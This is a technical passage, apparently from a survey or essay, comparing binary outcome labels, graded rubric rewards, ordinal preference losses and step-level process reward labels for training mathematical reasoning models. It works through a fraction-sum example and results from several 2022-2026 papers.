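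Correcting that one pair would require knowing that D is a flawed positive and A is not. Neither the outcome labels nor a corrected loss computed from them can distinguish the two.

Binary comparisons from many judges can show how strong a preference is, even if no judge gives a numerical score. If 90% of judges prefer the first of two solutions, but only 60% prefer the first of another two, the frequencies show that the first preference is stronger. This is the best argument for keeping binary labels and modelling their errors. Random flips bring those frequencies closer together, and robust DPO can correct for this. But the argument depends on judges who look at the reasoning and whose choices vary with its quality. A script that compares final answers prefers a right answer to a wrong one 100% of the time, even when the wrong solution is nearly correct.

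Clean labels have the same problem if they are binary. The datasets behind *CleanRM* began with ratings on a scale, which Pan and colleagues reduced to two values before adding any noise. Even a perfect correction would therefore recover only whether each response fell above or below the cutoff. If the experts who supplied the trusted 5% had kept their full scale, their labels would have distinguished a near miss from a hopeless attempt. A model trained to extend those judgments to the other 95% would then grade solutions rather than correct flipped labels.

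## The case for grading the whole solution

Unlike an outcome label, a score separates the near miss B from the hopeless attempt C, and the sound solution A from the flawed positive D. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write olympiad proofs and chose marks from 0 to 7 for this reason. The marks provide "dense, informative feedback instead of sparse success signals", so a better attempt at a problem that the model can't yet solve still scores higher than a worse one.

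Switching from outcome labels to grades usually changes more than the number of levels. The grader has to read the reasoning, and often has a marking scheme or a reference solution. Any of these could explain why a model trained on grades beats one trained on outcome labels. A strict examiner who reads every step but writes only "pass" or "fail" also separates A from D. Ranking B between A and C requires a third level, so the case for grades over binary labels rests on the few experiments that change only the number of levels.

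### A marking scheme for the sum

A marking scheme, or rubric, is a list for one problem of what earns and loses points. The schemes that Qu and colleagues use have checkpoints worth 7 points in total, a list of things that earn nothing, and deductions or caps. In that format, a scheme for 16/64 + 1/3 might read:

- **Checkpoints:** 3 points for reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by a valid operation, 3 for writing both fractions over a common denominator, 1 for adding them correctly.
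- **Zero credit:** adding the tops and adding the bottoms.
- **Cap:** at most 2 points if the solution gets 1/4 by an invalid operation.

| Solution | Reduction | Common denominator | Addition | Total | Grade after cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The cap matters more than it seems to. Without it D would keep its 4 points, and its GRPO advantage would be −0.09 instead of −0.61, so training would hardly discourage the digit-cancelling. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the basic rubric reward as a weighted sum,

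$$r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,s(c_k,x,y),$$

where $s$ scores the output on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. If each checkpoint is a separate criterion, no choice of weights reproduces the cap, because the value of D's valid addition depends on what came before it.

The first checkpoint is also worded too narrowly. The solution that works over a common denominator of 192 never reduces 16/64, so a marker who applied the checkpoint literally would give a sound argument only 4 points. "Handles 16/64 by valid operations" would be better wording.

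### Turning "slightly better" into a likelihood

Grades can enter training through comparisons. Annotators often record how much better one output is than another. Two public datasets of such comparisons, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, use seven labels from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Developers have mostly assigned numbers to such labels by hand. For example, the Llama 2 team tried subtracting a margin of 3 from the reward gap for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better".

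Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that nothing in the data justifies such numbers. They propose to learn them. Let $s$ be the difference between the two rewards, and let thresholds cut the line of possible differences into intervals, one for each label. The probability of a label whose interval runs from $l$ to $u$ is

$$P(\text{label})=\sigma(u-s)-\sigma(l-s),$$

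with infinite ends for the two outermost labels. This is the ordered logit model, a standard tool for ranked categories. Training minimizes $-\log P$ of the recorded labels and adjusts the reward model and the thresholds together.

With five labels separated by thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and a reward gap of 1, the model's predicted probabilities are 27% for "much better", 35% for "slightly better", 20% for "equal", and 18% for the two labels favouring the other output combined.

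Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, the ordinal loss can narrow a gap that is too wide for its label. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the gap $s$ is $\sigma(u-s)+\sigma(l-s)-1$, which is zero at the midpoint of the interval, so a "slightly better" label pulls the gap towards 1.25 from either side. If the model has A ahead of B by 3, the Bradley–Terry loss still widens the gap a little (0.05), while the ordinal loss narrows it (−0.66). "Much better" has no upper end, so A and C keep moving apart. The ordinal loss therefore uses the difference between a one-point lead and a seven-point lead, which binary pairs discard.

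A model that puts every pair in the right interval can always lower its loss further by scaling up the rewards and thresholds together. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that no finite optimum exists in that case, so they add a penalty on the squared thresholds.

They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which check whether a reward model scores the better answer higher. Their best version, which forces the thresholds for "better" and "worse" to mirror each other, had the highest average in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. But the rival methods also used the graded labels, so these results can't show whether grades beat binary labels.

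Afsharrad and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2 with an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which ignores the strength of each preference, and with an ordinal loss, which uses it. The Bradley–Terry model misranked 433 RewardBench pairs, and the ordinal model misranked 282. The annotators and training data were the same, so the gain comes from the extra levels and the loss that uses them, although this is only a single pair of runs.

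They also report that the average size of a wrong gap fell by 87%, from 3.83 to 0.50, and take this as a sign of better calibration. This is less convincing because the figures are in raw reward units, and the penalty on the thresholds keeps all the ordinal model's gaps small, including the correct ones.

None of this is strong evidence about mathematics. The two datasets consist of general assistant answers, and none of the 36 reward models in the main comparison scored above 0.592 on RM-Bench's mathematics questions, where guessing scores 0.5. The ordinal model learns something about strength. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, it predicted the exact label 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time, compared with 16% and 49% for thresholds fitted to an already trained margin-based model.

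In one test, Afsharrad and colleagues also deliberately moved labels one level up or down at random. Even when they moved every label, the RewardBench average was 0.846, against 0.843 with clean labels. They attribute this to the thresholds absorbing systematic biases. But moving a label one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it, and RewardBench only checks which answer ranks higher. The moves also went up and down equally often, so they don't imitate a marker who is always harsh.

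The other test replaced some labels with random ones. Replacing a quarter of them lowered the RewardBench average to 0.804, which the paper describes as matching the clean baseline, and left the RM-Bench score unchanged. Replacing half lowered the RewardBench average to 0.757. Only three of the seven possible labels reverse a given preference, so randomizing a quarter of the labels reverses about 11% of preferences. The tests included no binary model trained on similarly corrupted data, so they don't show that graded labels withstand errors better than binary ones.

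### Why finer labels might need less data

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give a theoretical reason to expect a gain from extra levels. They turn each label into a number $Z$ between 0 and 1, such as 0.75 for "slightly better", and use it as the target in the cross-entropy loss. Their one assumption about annotators is that the labels are right on average:

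$$\mathbb{E}[Z\mid x,y_1,y_2]=P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x),$$

where the right-hand side is the share of the whole population that prefers the first output. Liu and colleagues call this the wisdom of the crowd, after a 1907 report that fairgoers' guesses at the weight of an ox averaged within a pound of the truth.

Suppose that 80% of people prefer $y_1$, and that annotators choose between the two available labels closest to 0.8.

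| Available labels | Labels for this pair | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 (80%), 0 (20%) | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 (60%), 0.5 (40%) | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.75 (80%), 1 (20%) | 0.8 | 0.01 |

With unlimited data, a reward model would learn the same thing from all three rows because their averages are the same, but with limited data, less variable labels give the model less noise to fit. Liu and colleagues formalize this using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can match random plus and minus signs, and so how easily it can fit chance patterns in the sample. They prove that any graded labels that satisfy the assumption have a complexity no higher than that of binary labels that satisfy it.

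The assumption is demanding because it makes "slightly better" a claim about how many people agree. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that the label means 75% of the population would prefer that output. But people can all agree on which output is better even when the difference in quality is small. Everyone who checks the last line of B will prefer A, so the correct label for A over B is 1, the same as for A over C, and the one-point difference disappears again. The ordered logit model handles this case better because it allows every annotator to call A "slightly better".

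Outcome labels violate the assumption because they rank D above B regardless of what share of readers would choose B. The theorem therefore compares careful graded judgments with careful binary ones, and does not cover the outcome labels that most developers of reasoning models use.

The accompanying experiment is still the cleanest test of the number of label levels. Liu and colleagues treated a strong 27-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and drew labels from its probabilities, so the assumption held by construction. They trained two small reward models on the same pairs with different sets of labels, five times each, and measured accuracy on RewardBench.

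| Accuracy on RewardBench (%) | Two labels | Three labels | Five labels | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 76.7 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 82.4 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 87.0 |

Adding a third label, for ties, gives nearly all of the gain from using five. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, going from two labels to exact probabilities gained only about half a point. So coarse grading seems to help a reward model on unfamiliar material, and finer grading seems to add little more. Because the labels were simulated, these results don't show whether people or models assign five levels as accurately as two.

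### A rubric for every problem

Grades can also serve directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from reaching right answers by bad reasoning in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They call a jump to a correct result with no valid derivation a Miracle Step. Their list of such faults also includes D's cancelling of the sixes in 16/64, under "numerical coincidence".

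To build their grader, the Rubric Reward Model, Mang and colleagues first had Gemini-2.5-Pro write a 10-point marking scheme for each problem. They told it to avoid vague terms such as "rigor" and to list actions that a marker can observe, such as stating the theorem that links a calculation to the conclusion. They also banned separate criteria for particular methods, and this ban would protect the solution over 192. They dropped every problem on which Gemini's own answer disagreed with the reference answer.

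Gemini then scored solutions from itself and from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against these schemes. When Mang and colleagues checked 1,320 of the scores by hand, they found 12 too high and 7 too low. Finally, they trained the Qwen model to do the scoring. It first learned to imitate Gemini's analyses and scores, then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R=1-\frac{|s_{\text{pred}}-s_{\text{target}}|}{10},$$

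so that giving a 6 where Gemini gave a 7 earns 0.9.

The finished grader supplied the rewards for training another copy of the same Qwen model for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems. A control run used outcome labels as the rewards but was otherwise identical.

Mang and colleagues measured the results with Verified Pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts has both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, Verified Pass@1024 was 26.7% (roughly 8 problems) for the control and 62.6% (roughly 19) for the model trained on rubric scores. Miracle Steps fell by 71% across the four test sets.

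Verified Pass@1024 rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and its gap with ordinary Pass@1024, which ignores reasoning, shrank from 31.2 to 21.3 points. Ordinary Pass@1024 must therefore have risen from 57.9% to 83.9%. About 26 of the 36 points of improvement in the verified score come from finding more right answers, and only about 10 come from the narrower gap. The control was trained on right answers alone and still found fewer of them.

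Gemini wrote the schemes, scored the training data and judged the results, which could have biased the comparison. Mang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human annotators and found about 88% agreement for both models. Of the 304 solutions that reached the right answer but that the humans called flawed, Gemini accepted 9, and 8 of those came from the control. If its leniency distorted the result, it probably helped the control.

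The cause of the improvement is much less clear, because the rubric run had eleven reward levels instead of two, a grader that read the reasoning, and marking schemes from a far stronger model. Mang and colleagues admit that they can't separate the effect of the rubrics from that of the stronger model that wrote them. They would have liked Gemini to score solutions without rubrics, but they estimate that step-level scoring would take about 200 calls per problem, compared with one call to write a rubric.

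A different control would isolate the effect of the intermediate scores without a new grader. It would reward a score of 10 with 1 and every other score with 0. Mang and colleagues used the same cutoff when they tested how well the grader detects flawed positives, treating any score below 10 as a sign of a flaw. The grader got an F1 score, which combines missed flaws and false alarms, of 0.693. An untrained Qwen model that answered yes or no from a general list of faults got 0.549. Both gave binary verdicts in this test, so the grader's lead must come from the problem-specific schemes and the training on Gemini's scores. The intermediate scores do carry information, since the share of flawed solutions fell from 98.2% at a score of 0 to 17.6% at 10, but nobody tested how much of that information the policy used.

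### Marks for proofs

Many proofs have no final answer on which to base an outcome label, so a grader has to read the argument. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) trained a verifier to score proofs at three levels: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for fatal errors or severe gaps.

On this scale A would get 1, B probably 0.5, and C and D 0. The GRPO advantages would be +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, with the same signs as under 7-point grades. A single intermediate level is enough to stop training from penalizing the near miss, at least in this group, but it doesn't distinguish C from D.

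Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier received a reward of $1-|s'-s|$ for predicting a score of $s'$ when they gave $s$. It could therefore get full reward for a flawed proof by predicting the right score and inventing the flaw. Shao and colleagues added a second model that checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by this model's rating raised the average rating of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, and its predicted scores stayed equally accurate.

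The model that writes the proofs also grades its own work, and its reward combines the two:

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m.$$

$s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score that the model gives itself, and $m$ is the rating of its self-assessment. For a flawed but mostly sound proof, the model earns at most 0.62 if it admits the flaw and at most 0.50 if it claims the proof is perfect. For a worthless proof, it earns at most 0.24 if it admits the proof is worthless and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. The model thus gets partial credit for accurately describing what is missing as well as for partial progress.

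As the proofs improved, marking them by hand became slower. Shao and colleagues switched to running the verifier many times on each proof and keeping the lowest score that enough checks confirmed. This procedure replaced the human markers in the last two rounds of training. The resulting model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human scored 90. These results required a great deal of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof.

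These results depend on the verifier evaluating the argument, which it does without a reference solution. It is unknown whether the middle score of 0.5 contributed anything, because Shao and colleagues report no run in which it counts as 0.

QED-Nano has 4 billion parameters, against 685 billion for DeepSeekMath-V2, and uses a finer grading scale. Gemini 3 Pro wrote QED-Nano's marking schemes in a format taken from ProofGrader, an earlier proof-marking system. In one scheme, a student earns 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it is periodic. Training used GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem.

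Reinforcement learning requires grading a very large number of solutions, so Qu and colleagues wanted a fast grader. To compare candidate graders, they subtracted each grader's average score for a problem from its individual scores on that problem, then measured how far the results were from those of a trusted grader. A grader that adds a point to every solution's score does no worse on this measure. The extra point does no harm in GRPO either, because GRPO also subtracts the average.

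On 438 solutions marked by humans, the open model GPT-OSS-20B had an average error of 1.21 points when prompted to follow the marking scheme strictly, and 1.36 to 1.57 points with four other prompts. On problems like those in training, taking Gemini 3 Pro's marks as correct, its average error was 1.19 points. A model six times larger had an average error of 1.16 points, so Qu and colleagues kept the smaller one.

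They also tried giving the grader a reference proof along with the scheme. The errors rose slightly, to 1.26 for the small model and 1.24 for the large one. This is the only direct test of what a reference solution adds, and it suggests that a grader with a detailed marking scheme doesn't need one. The errors may have risen because the proof led the grader to mark down valid arguments that took a different route.

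An average marking error of 1.2 points is larger than the one-point difference between A and B, so a seven-point scale may not provide seven usable levels. In a group of three perfect solutions and one near miss, GRPO magnifies that one-point difference into an advantage of −1.73 for the near miss, and much of the training signal could be marking error.

Qu and colleagues first trained their model to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2 and then applied reinforcement learning with the marks as rewards.

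| Score (%) | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |

Reinforcement learning added almost nothing on the first set of proofs and 12 points on the second. The prompt that the grader used in training also came from ProofBench, so the model may partly have learned to suit that style of marking. This can't explain the 10-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench, which is scored only on final answers.

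Better length control might explain some of it. After imitation, the model tended to ramble, and early in reinforcement learning about 60% of its outputs exceeded the length limit. Any reward that gives nothing for an unfinished proof, even a binary one, would discourage that. Qu and colleagues didn't report a run that rewarded only proofs scoring a full 7. Such a run would get no signal from problems where no rollout reaches 7, so the lower marks are most likely to make a difference on those problems.

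## The case for labelling each step

A grade of 6 out of 7 shows that the near miss B is almost right, but not which line is wrong. In GRPO, B's two valid lines would still get the same advantage as its faulty sum. Supporters of step labels think the problem is judging the whole solution at once, and that two values are enough if each label covers a single step.

A step after a mistake can be labelled by whether it is valid given the steps before it, or by whether the solution as a whole is still correct at that point. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), which builds artificial chains of logic, labels each step the first way.

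| Solution | Is this step valid given the earlier ones? | Is the solution correct so far? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| B | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Either way, B gets credit for two sound steps, and D's labels now differ from A's. The two methods differ only on D's last two lines, which are valid but depend on an invalid one. In a proof language such as Lean, a computer can check each step, but for reasoning in ordinary prose, somebody has to read the steps or estimate their labels.

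### Labels from human readers

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of step labels and outcome labels. Annotators read model solutions to the school problems in GSM8K and marked the first major mistake, if there was one. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistaken step and all later ones counted as incorrect. After the team removed unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems, 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions remained.

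The instructions defined a major mistake as a step that states something incorrect, or one that a solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. D's first line might not count as a major mistake under this definition. Striking out the sixes is invalid, but the resulting statement, that 16/64 equals 1/4, is true, and a solver wouldn't have to undo it. Annotators who label steps will catch a flawed positive only if they judge whether each line was validly derived as well as whether it is true.

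Uesato and colleagues trained one reward model on outcome labels and another on step labels, and used each to choose among 96 solutions per problem from the same 70-billion-parameter model. The chosen answer was wrong 14.8% of the time with outcome labels and 14.1% with step labels. Among right answers, 4.4% had at least one wrong step with outcome labels and 3.5% with step labels. The rule for handling disagreement between annotators affects this last figure far more than the type of label does. It would be 0.5% if both annotators had to see an error and 6.5% if one was enough.

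The reward model trained on outcome labels had largely learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed more closely with the step labels than with the outcome labels. A wrong step in a short school problem usually leads to a wrong answer, so detecting wrong steps is a good way to predict the outcome. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold on other datasets.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems and collected far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Annotators could label a step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for ambiguous steps, such as those that are technically valid but a poor idea, or subtly misleading. This let the team decide later whether to count ambiguous steps as right or wrong.

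"Let's Verify Step by Step" uses step labels only up to the first error. For a correct solution, step labels and a whole-solution label carry the same information, namely that every step is right. For an incorrect solution, the step labels add only the position of the first mistake. Marking that position takes almost no extra work when there is no final answer to check, because a reader must already find a mistake to call the solution wrong.

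A process reward model, which scores each step, was trained on these labels and then picked its highest-scored solution from many for each of 500 test problems. Its pick had the right answer 78.2% of the time. On 234 recent exam questions, the figure was 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcome labels. But the two models were trained on different solutions, and the step-labelled set consisted mostly of convincing wrong ones.

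Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. They used their large process reward model in place of human annotators to label the same solutions in two ways, step by step and with a single verdict on each solution. They made a third set of labels by checking only the final answers. The single verdicts produced a better reward model than the answer checks did, so judging the reasoning helps even when the label is only "right" or "wrong". Step labels did better still, at every dataset size. Because the same model supplied the verdicts and the step labels, this extra gain must come from labelling steps rather than whole solutions. This is the most direct evidence for labelling each step, although the annotator was simulated and the test measured only whether final answers were correct.

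Step labels don't give a near miss more credit when developers combine them into one score. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each step is correct. If a reward model gives each valid step 0.95 and each invalid one 0.10, A scores 0.86, the near miss B scores 0.09 and the hopeless attempt C scores 0.10. B scores slightly below C because it has more steps to multiply. B benefits only if training uses the step scores separately.

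Steps can also be hard to judge. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a language model to label the steps of a system that searches for information and answers questions. When frontier models repeated the labelling, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for the reasoning in between. Agreement on reasoning was low partly because the criterion was whether it added new and useful information, and usefulness is probably harder to agree on than validity.

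### Estimating a label from what follows

Human step labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a way to produce them automatically. Stop a solution after a given step, let a language model finish it $K$ times, and count how many of the endings reach the right answer. This is Monte Carlo estimation, which means estimating a quantity by random sampling. It yields two possible labels:

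$$\text{soft}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\{\text{ending }k\text{ is right}\},\qquad \text{hard}=\max_k \mathbf{1}\{\text{ending }k\text{ is right}\}.$$

If 3 of 8 endings are right, the soft label is 3/8 = 0.375, and the hard label is 1 because one right ending is enough. Other developers set a higher threshold. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) used a success rate of 0.5 as the threshold for labelling reasoning about gene experiments, so 3 out of 8 would get a hard label of 0.

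Reinforcement learning with rewards for each step raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. These gains are measured against the starting model, so they don't show how much step rewards add over outcome rewards.

Either label can be too high for a faulty line or too low for a correct one. Suppose the model continues from B's last line, 8/12, and writes "check: 3 + 4 is 7, so the answer is 7/12". The final answer is right, so the faulty line gets a hard label of 1. A weak model that tends to add the tops and the bottoms of fractions may fail all eight times even after A's correct first line, which then gets a 0.

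More sampling doesn't solve this, because it reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

| Step | Endings that are right | Chance of a wrong hard label, K = 8 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, but the model is weak | 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| Invalid, but the model sometimes repairs it | 5% | 34% | 96% |

D is a harder case because its first line gives the right value, so later steps have nothing to correct. Every competent continuation from 1/4 reaches 7/12, so the invalid digit-cancelling gets the same label as A's valid division. The labels would be the same even with a perfect model and unlimited samples. Monte Carlo labels are outcome labels on the continuations, so they miss a step that is right by luck, just as an outcome label misses a solution that is right by luck.

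### Hard labels against soft ones

Alibaba's Qwen team learned how much this matters when its own process reward models performed worse than it had hoped. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 7-billion-parameter models trained on labels from different sources, using two tests. In ProcessBench, a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on sound ones. In the other test, the reward model picked one of eight solutions, which was graded only on its final answer.

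| Source of step labels | Samples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy when picking from eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Monte Carlo and judge in agreement | 1.5 million | 73.5 | 67.6 |

In the first three rows, the two tests give opposite rankings. Zhang and colleagues explain this by arguing that a process reward model should judge whether a step is correct, whereas a Monte Carlo label estimates the chance that the solution will reach the correct answer. That estimate is useful for picking right answers but misleading for finding errors. Even for picking answers, none of the first three models beat a majority vote among the eight solutions, which scored 66.2%.

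As expected, a forecast fails most badly on flawed positives, which are solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. On those in ProcessBench, a model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error 3.8% of the time, averaged over four sets of problems, compared with 38.2% for a model trained on PRM800K and 53.9% for the model in the last row.

That last model was trained only on solutions where the Monte Carlo labels and a 72-billion-parameter judge model agreed on the location of the first error. This consensus filter reduced 3 million samples to 1.5 million. Zhang and colleagues trained on hard and soft labels before and after filtering. The choice of label made little difference before filtering, which they attribute to noise hiding any advantage, but hard labels did much better on both tests afterwards.

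This result seems to count against finer labels, since with eight endings the soft label has nine levels and the hard label has two. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for it. First, a step is either correct or not, so a soft label below 1 on a valid step blurs the distinction the model should learn. Second, eight samples give only a rough estimate. A success rate of 0.375 has a standard error of about 0.17, so a neighbouring step with the same true rate could easily get 0.25 or 0.5.

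They also tried cutoffs from 1/8 to 7/8 for the hard label, and results worsened as the cutoff rose. The best rule called a step wrong only if all eight endings failed.

The comparison after filtering favours hard labels more than it seems to. The filter kept a solution if the judge confirmed the error position that the hard labels implied, but nobody checked whether 0.375 was a better value than 0.5 or 0.75, so Zhang and colleagues in effect compared verified hard labels with unverified soft ones. If the target is validity, the extra levels in soft labels also measure the wrong thing. A soft label on B's second line measures how often one particular model can add 3 and 4, whereas a marker who gives B 6 points out of 7 is grading how much of the reasoning is sound.

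### Repairing the estimates

Discarding half the data and running a 72-billion-parameter judge takes a lot of compute, so others have tried to correct the Monte Carlo labels. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) began by comparing estimated positions of the first error with human annotations. Estimates that were too early occurred mostly on problems that the sampling model rarely solved. On problems that it usually solved, the estimate was more often too late, typically by only a step or two, because the model could correct the first error and failed only after further errors had accumulated.

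Their correction follows from these two patterns. Steps well before the estimated error keep a hard label. From two steps before it onwards, where the estimate is least certain, the label becomes

$$\hat y=\min\left(\frac{c}{SC},\,1\right),$$

where $c$ is the soft label and $SC$ is the share of fresh attempts at the problem that the sampling model gets right. If the model solves the problem three times in four, a step with 3 good endings out of 8 gets 0.375/0.75 = 0.5. The division is meant to stop a weak model's failures from counting against the step. A tolerance of two steps worked better than hard labels throughout or soft labels throughout.

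Ding and colleagues' reward model scored an F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench, against 56.5 for the same base model trained on PRM800K. This comparison is more useful than the rise they report from 19.9, which was the score of a model they only prompted to find errors. That rise therefore includes everything gained from training as a reward model. The average also hides a weakness on hard problems. On Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set, the new model passed only 53.1% of the error-free solutions, against 86.3% for the model trained on human labels.

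The method also does not find the errors in flawed positives. It estimates step labels only for solutions with a wrong answer, and on problems that the sampling model usually solves, it treats every step of a right-answer solution as correct. Checking a ten-step solution would require 80 extra endings, which Ding and colleagues considered too much computation for the few errors it might uncover.

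*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses repairs by having a language model decide whether each successful ending explicitly corrects the step in question. An ending that does so counts as a failure, so the check on B's faulty line would no longer earn that line a label of 1.

After that, the process reward model's score replaces any training label it differs from by more than a threshold, and training starts again with a lower threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, a step with a label of 1 and a score of 0.35 gets a new label of 0.35. This brings back soft labels, but they now reflect the reward model's uncertainty about the step instead of the sampler's success rate.

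| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy when picking from eight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo labels | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| With repaired endings counted as failures | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| With revised labels as well | 57.4 | 75.9 |

The gain of 27 points in F1 is large, and the first two rows differ only in the labels. In one example from the paper, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The model trained on plain Monte Carlo labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final model gave it 35.8. In another solution, the first model gave a correct conversion from base 3 a score of 40.3, and the final model gave it 89.1. In choosing answers, the improved reward model only drew level with a majority vote, at 75.8%.

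Xie and colleagues justify the revisions by saying that few labels are still wrong once the repairs are removed, so a strong disagreement probably means a bad label, but their own check doesn't support this. With the sampler and judge they used for training, the labels matched human labels 66.5% of the time before the correction and 69.3% after it, so nearly a third were still wrong. Self-revision worked anyway, perhaps because the remaining errors were irregular enough for the model to learn the general pattern despite them. Digit-cancelling, however, would produce regular errors. No ending ever corrects it, so the judge never finds a correction and every label is a 1.

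### Learning the steps from one label per solution

If step labels are so hard to estimate, a developer might skip them and let the model work out which step to blame. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, do this on the principle that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one step is wrong. Their model gives each point in the solution a probability $p_t$ that an error has occurred by then. A weighted average turns these into one probability for the solution:

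$$\hat p=\sum_t w_t\,p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

The most suspicious points get the most weight, and a smaller $\alpha$ makes the weighting more extreme. Training compares $\hat p$ with a single label for the whole solution.

Copying the outcome label onto every token gave the opening shared by A and B an error probability of one half. With this approach, A's label pushes that probability towards 0, while B's label only requires a high value somewhere in B, which the faulty last line can supply. The model can therefore learn that the opening is sound even though half its labels are wrong.

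The value of $\hat p$ depends heavily on $\alpha$. If the model judges B's three lines correctly, with error probabilities of 0, 0 and 1, then $\hat p$ is 0.99 at $\alpha=0.2$ but only 0.58 at $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=1$ the loss is still high, so training on B's label keeps raising the error probabilities of its two valid lines. Taking only the highest probability would avoid this, but when Jia and colleagues tried it, the model stopped judging steps and gave values near zero until the last one, where it predicted the outcome.

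They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with several methods on Math-Shepherd's solutions, or on new solutions to the same problems. Their method, which used only final answers, reached a ProcessBench F1 of 40.2. Monte Carlo step labels gave 27.8, and the correction from *SCAN* raised that only to 29.1. The large gain that Ding and colleagues reported therefore seems to depend on their own data and sampling model, or on how they selected problems.

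This method also goes wrong when labels come from final answers, because D is then labelled as having no wrong steps. To measure the effect, Jia and colleagues took 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, half of them with errors, and gave each a single label based on the human step labels. They then replaced some of the correct solutions with flawed ones still labelled "correct".

| Correct solutions replaced | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
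|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench F1 | 64.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 | 62.8 | 62.0 |

The loss is small, and most of it appears at the first 5%, so some of it may be ordinary variation between runs. But the replacements only had to contain an error, not reach the right answer. Many probably ended in a wrong answer, because PRM800K consists mostly of wrong-answer solutions. Their errors would have resembled those in solutions labelled "incorrect", from which the model could learn that such errors are bad. Real flawed positives are labelled more consistently. If a trick reaches the right answer whenever the model uses it, the training labels never mark it as a mistake.

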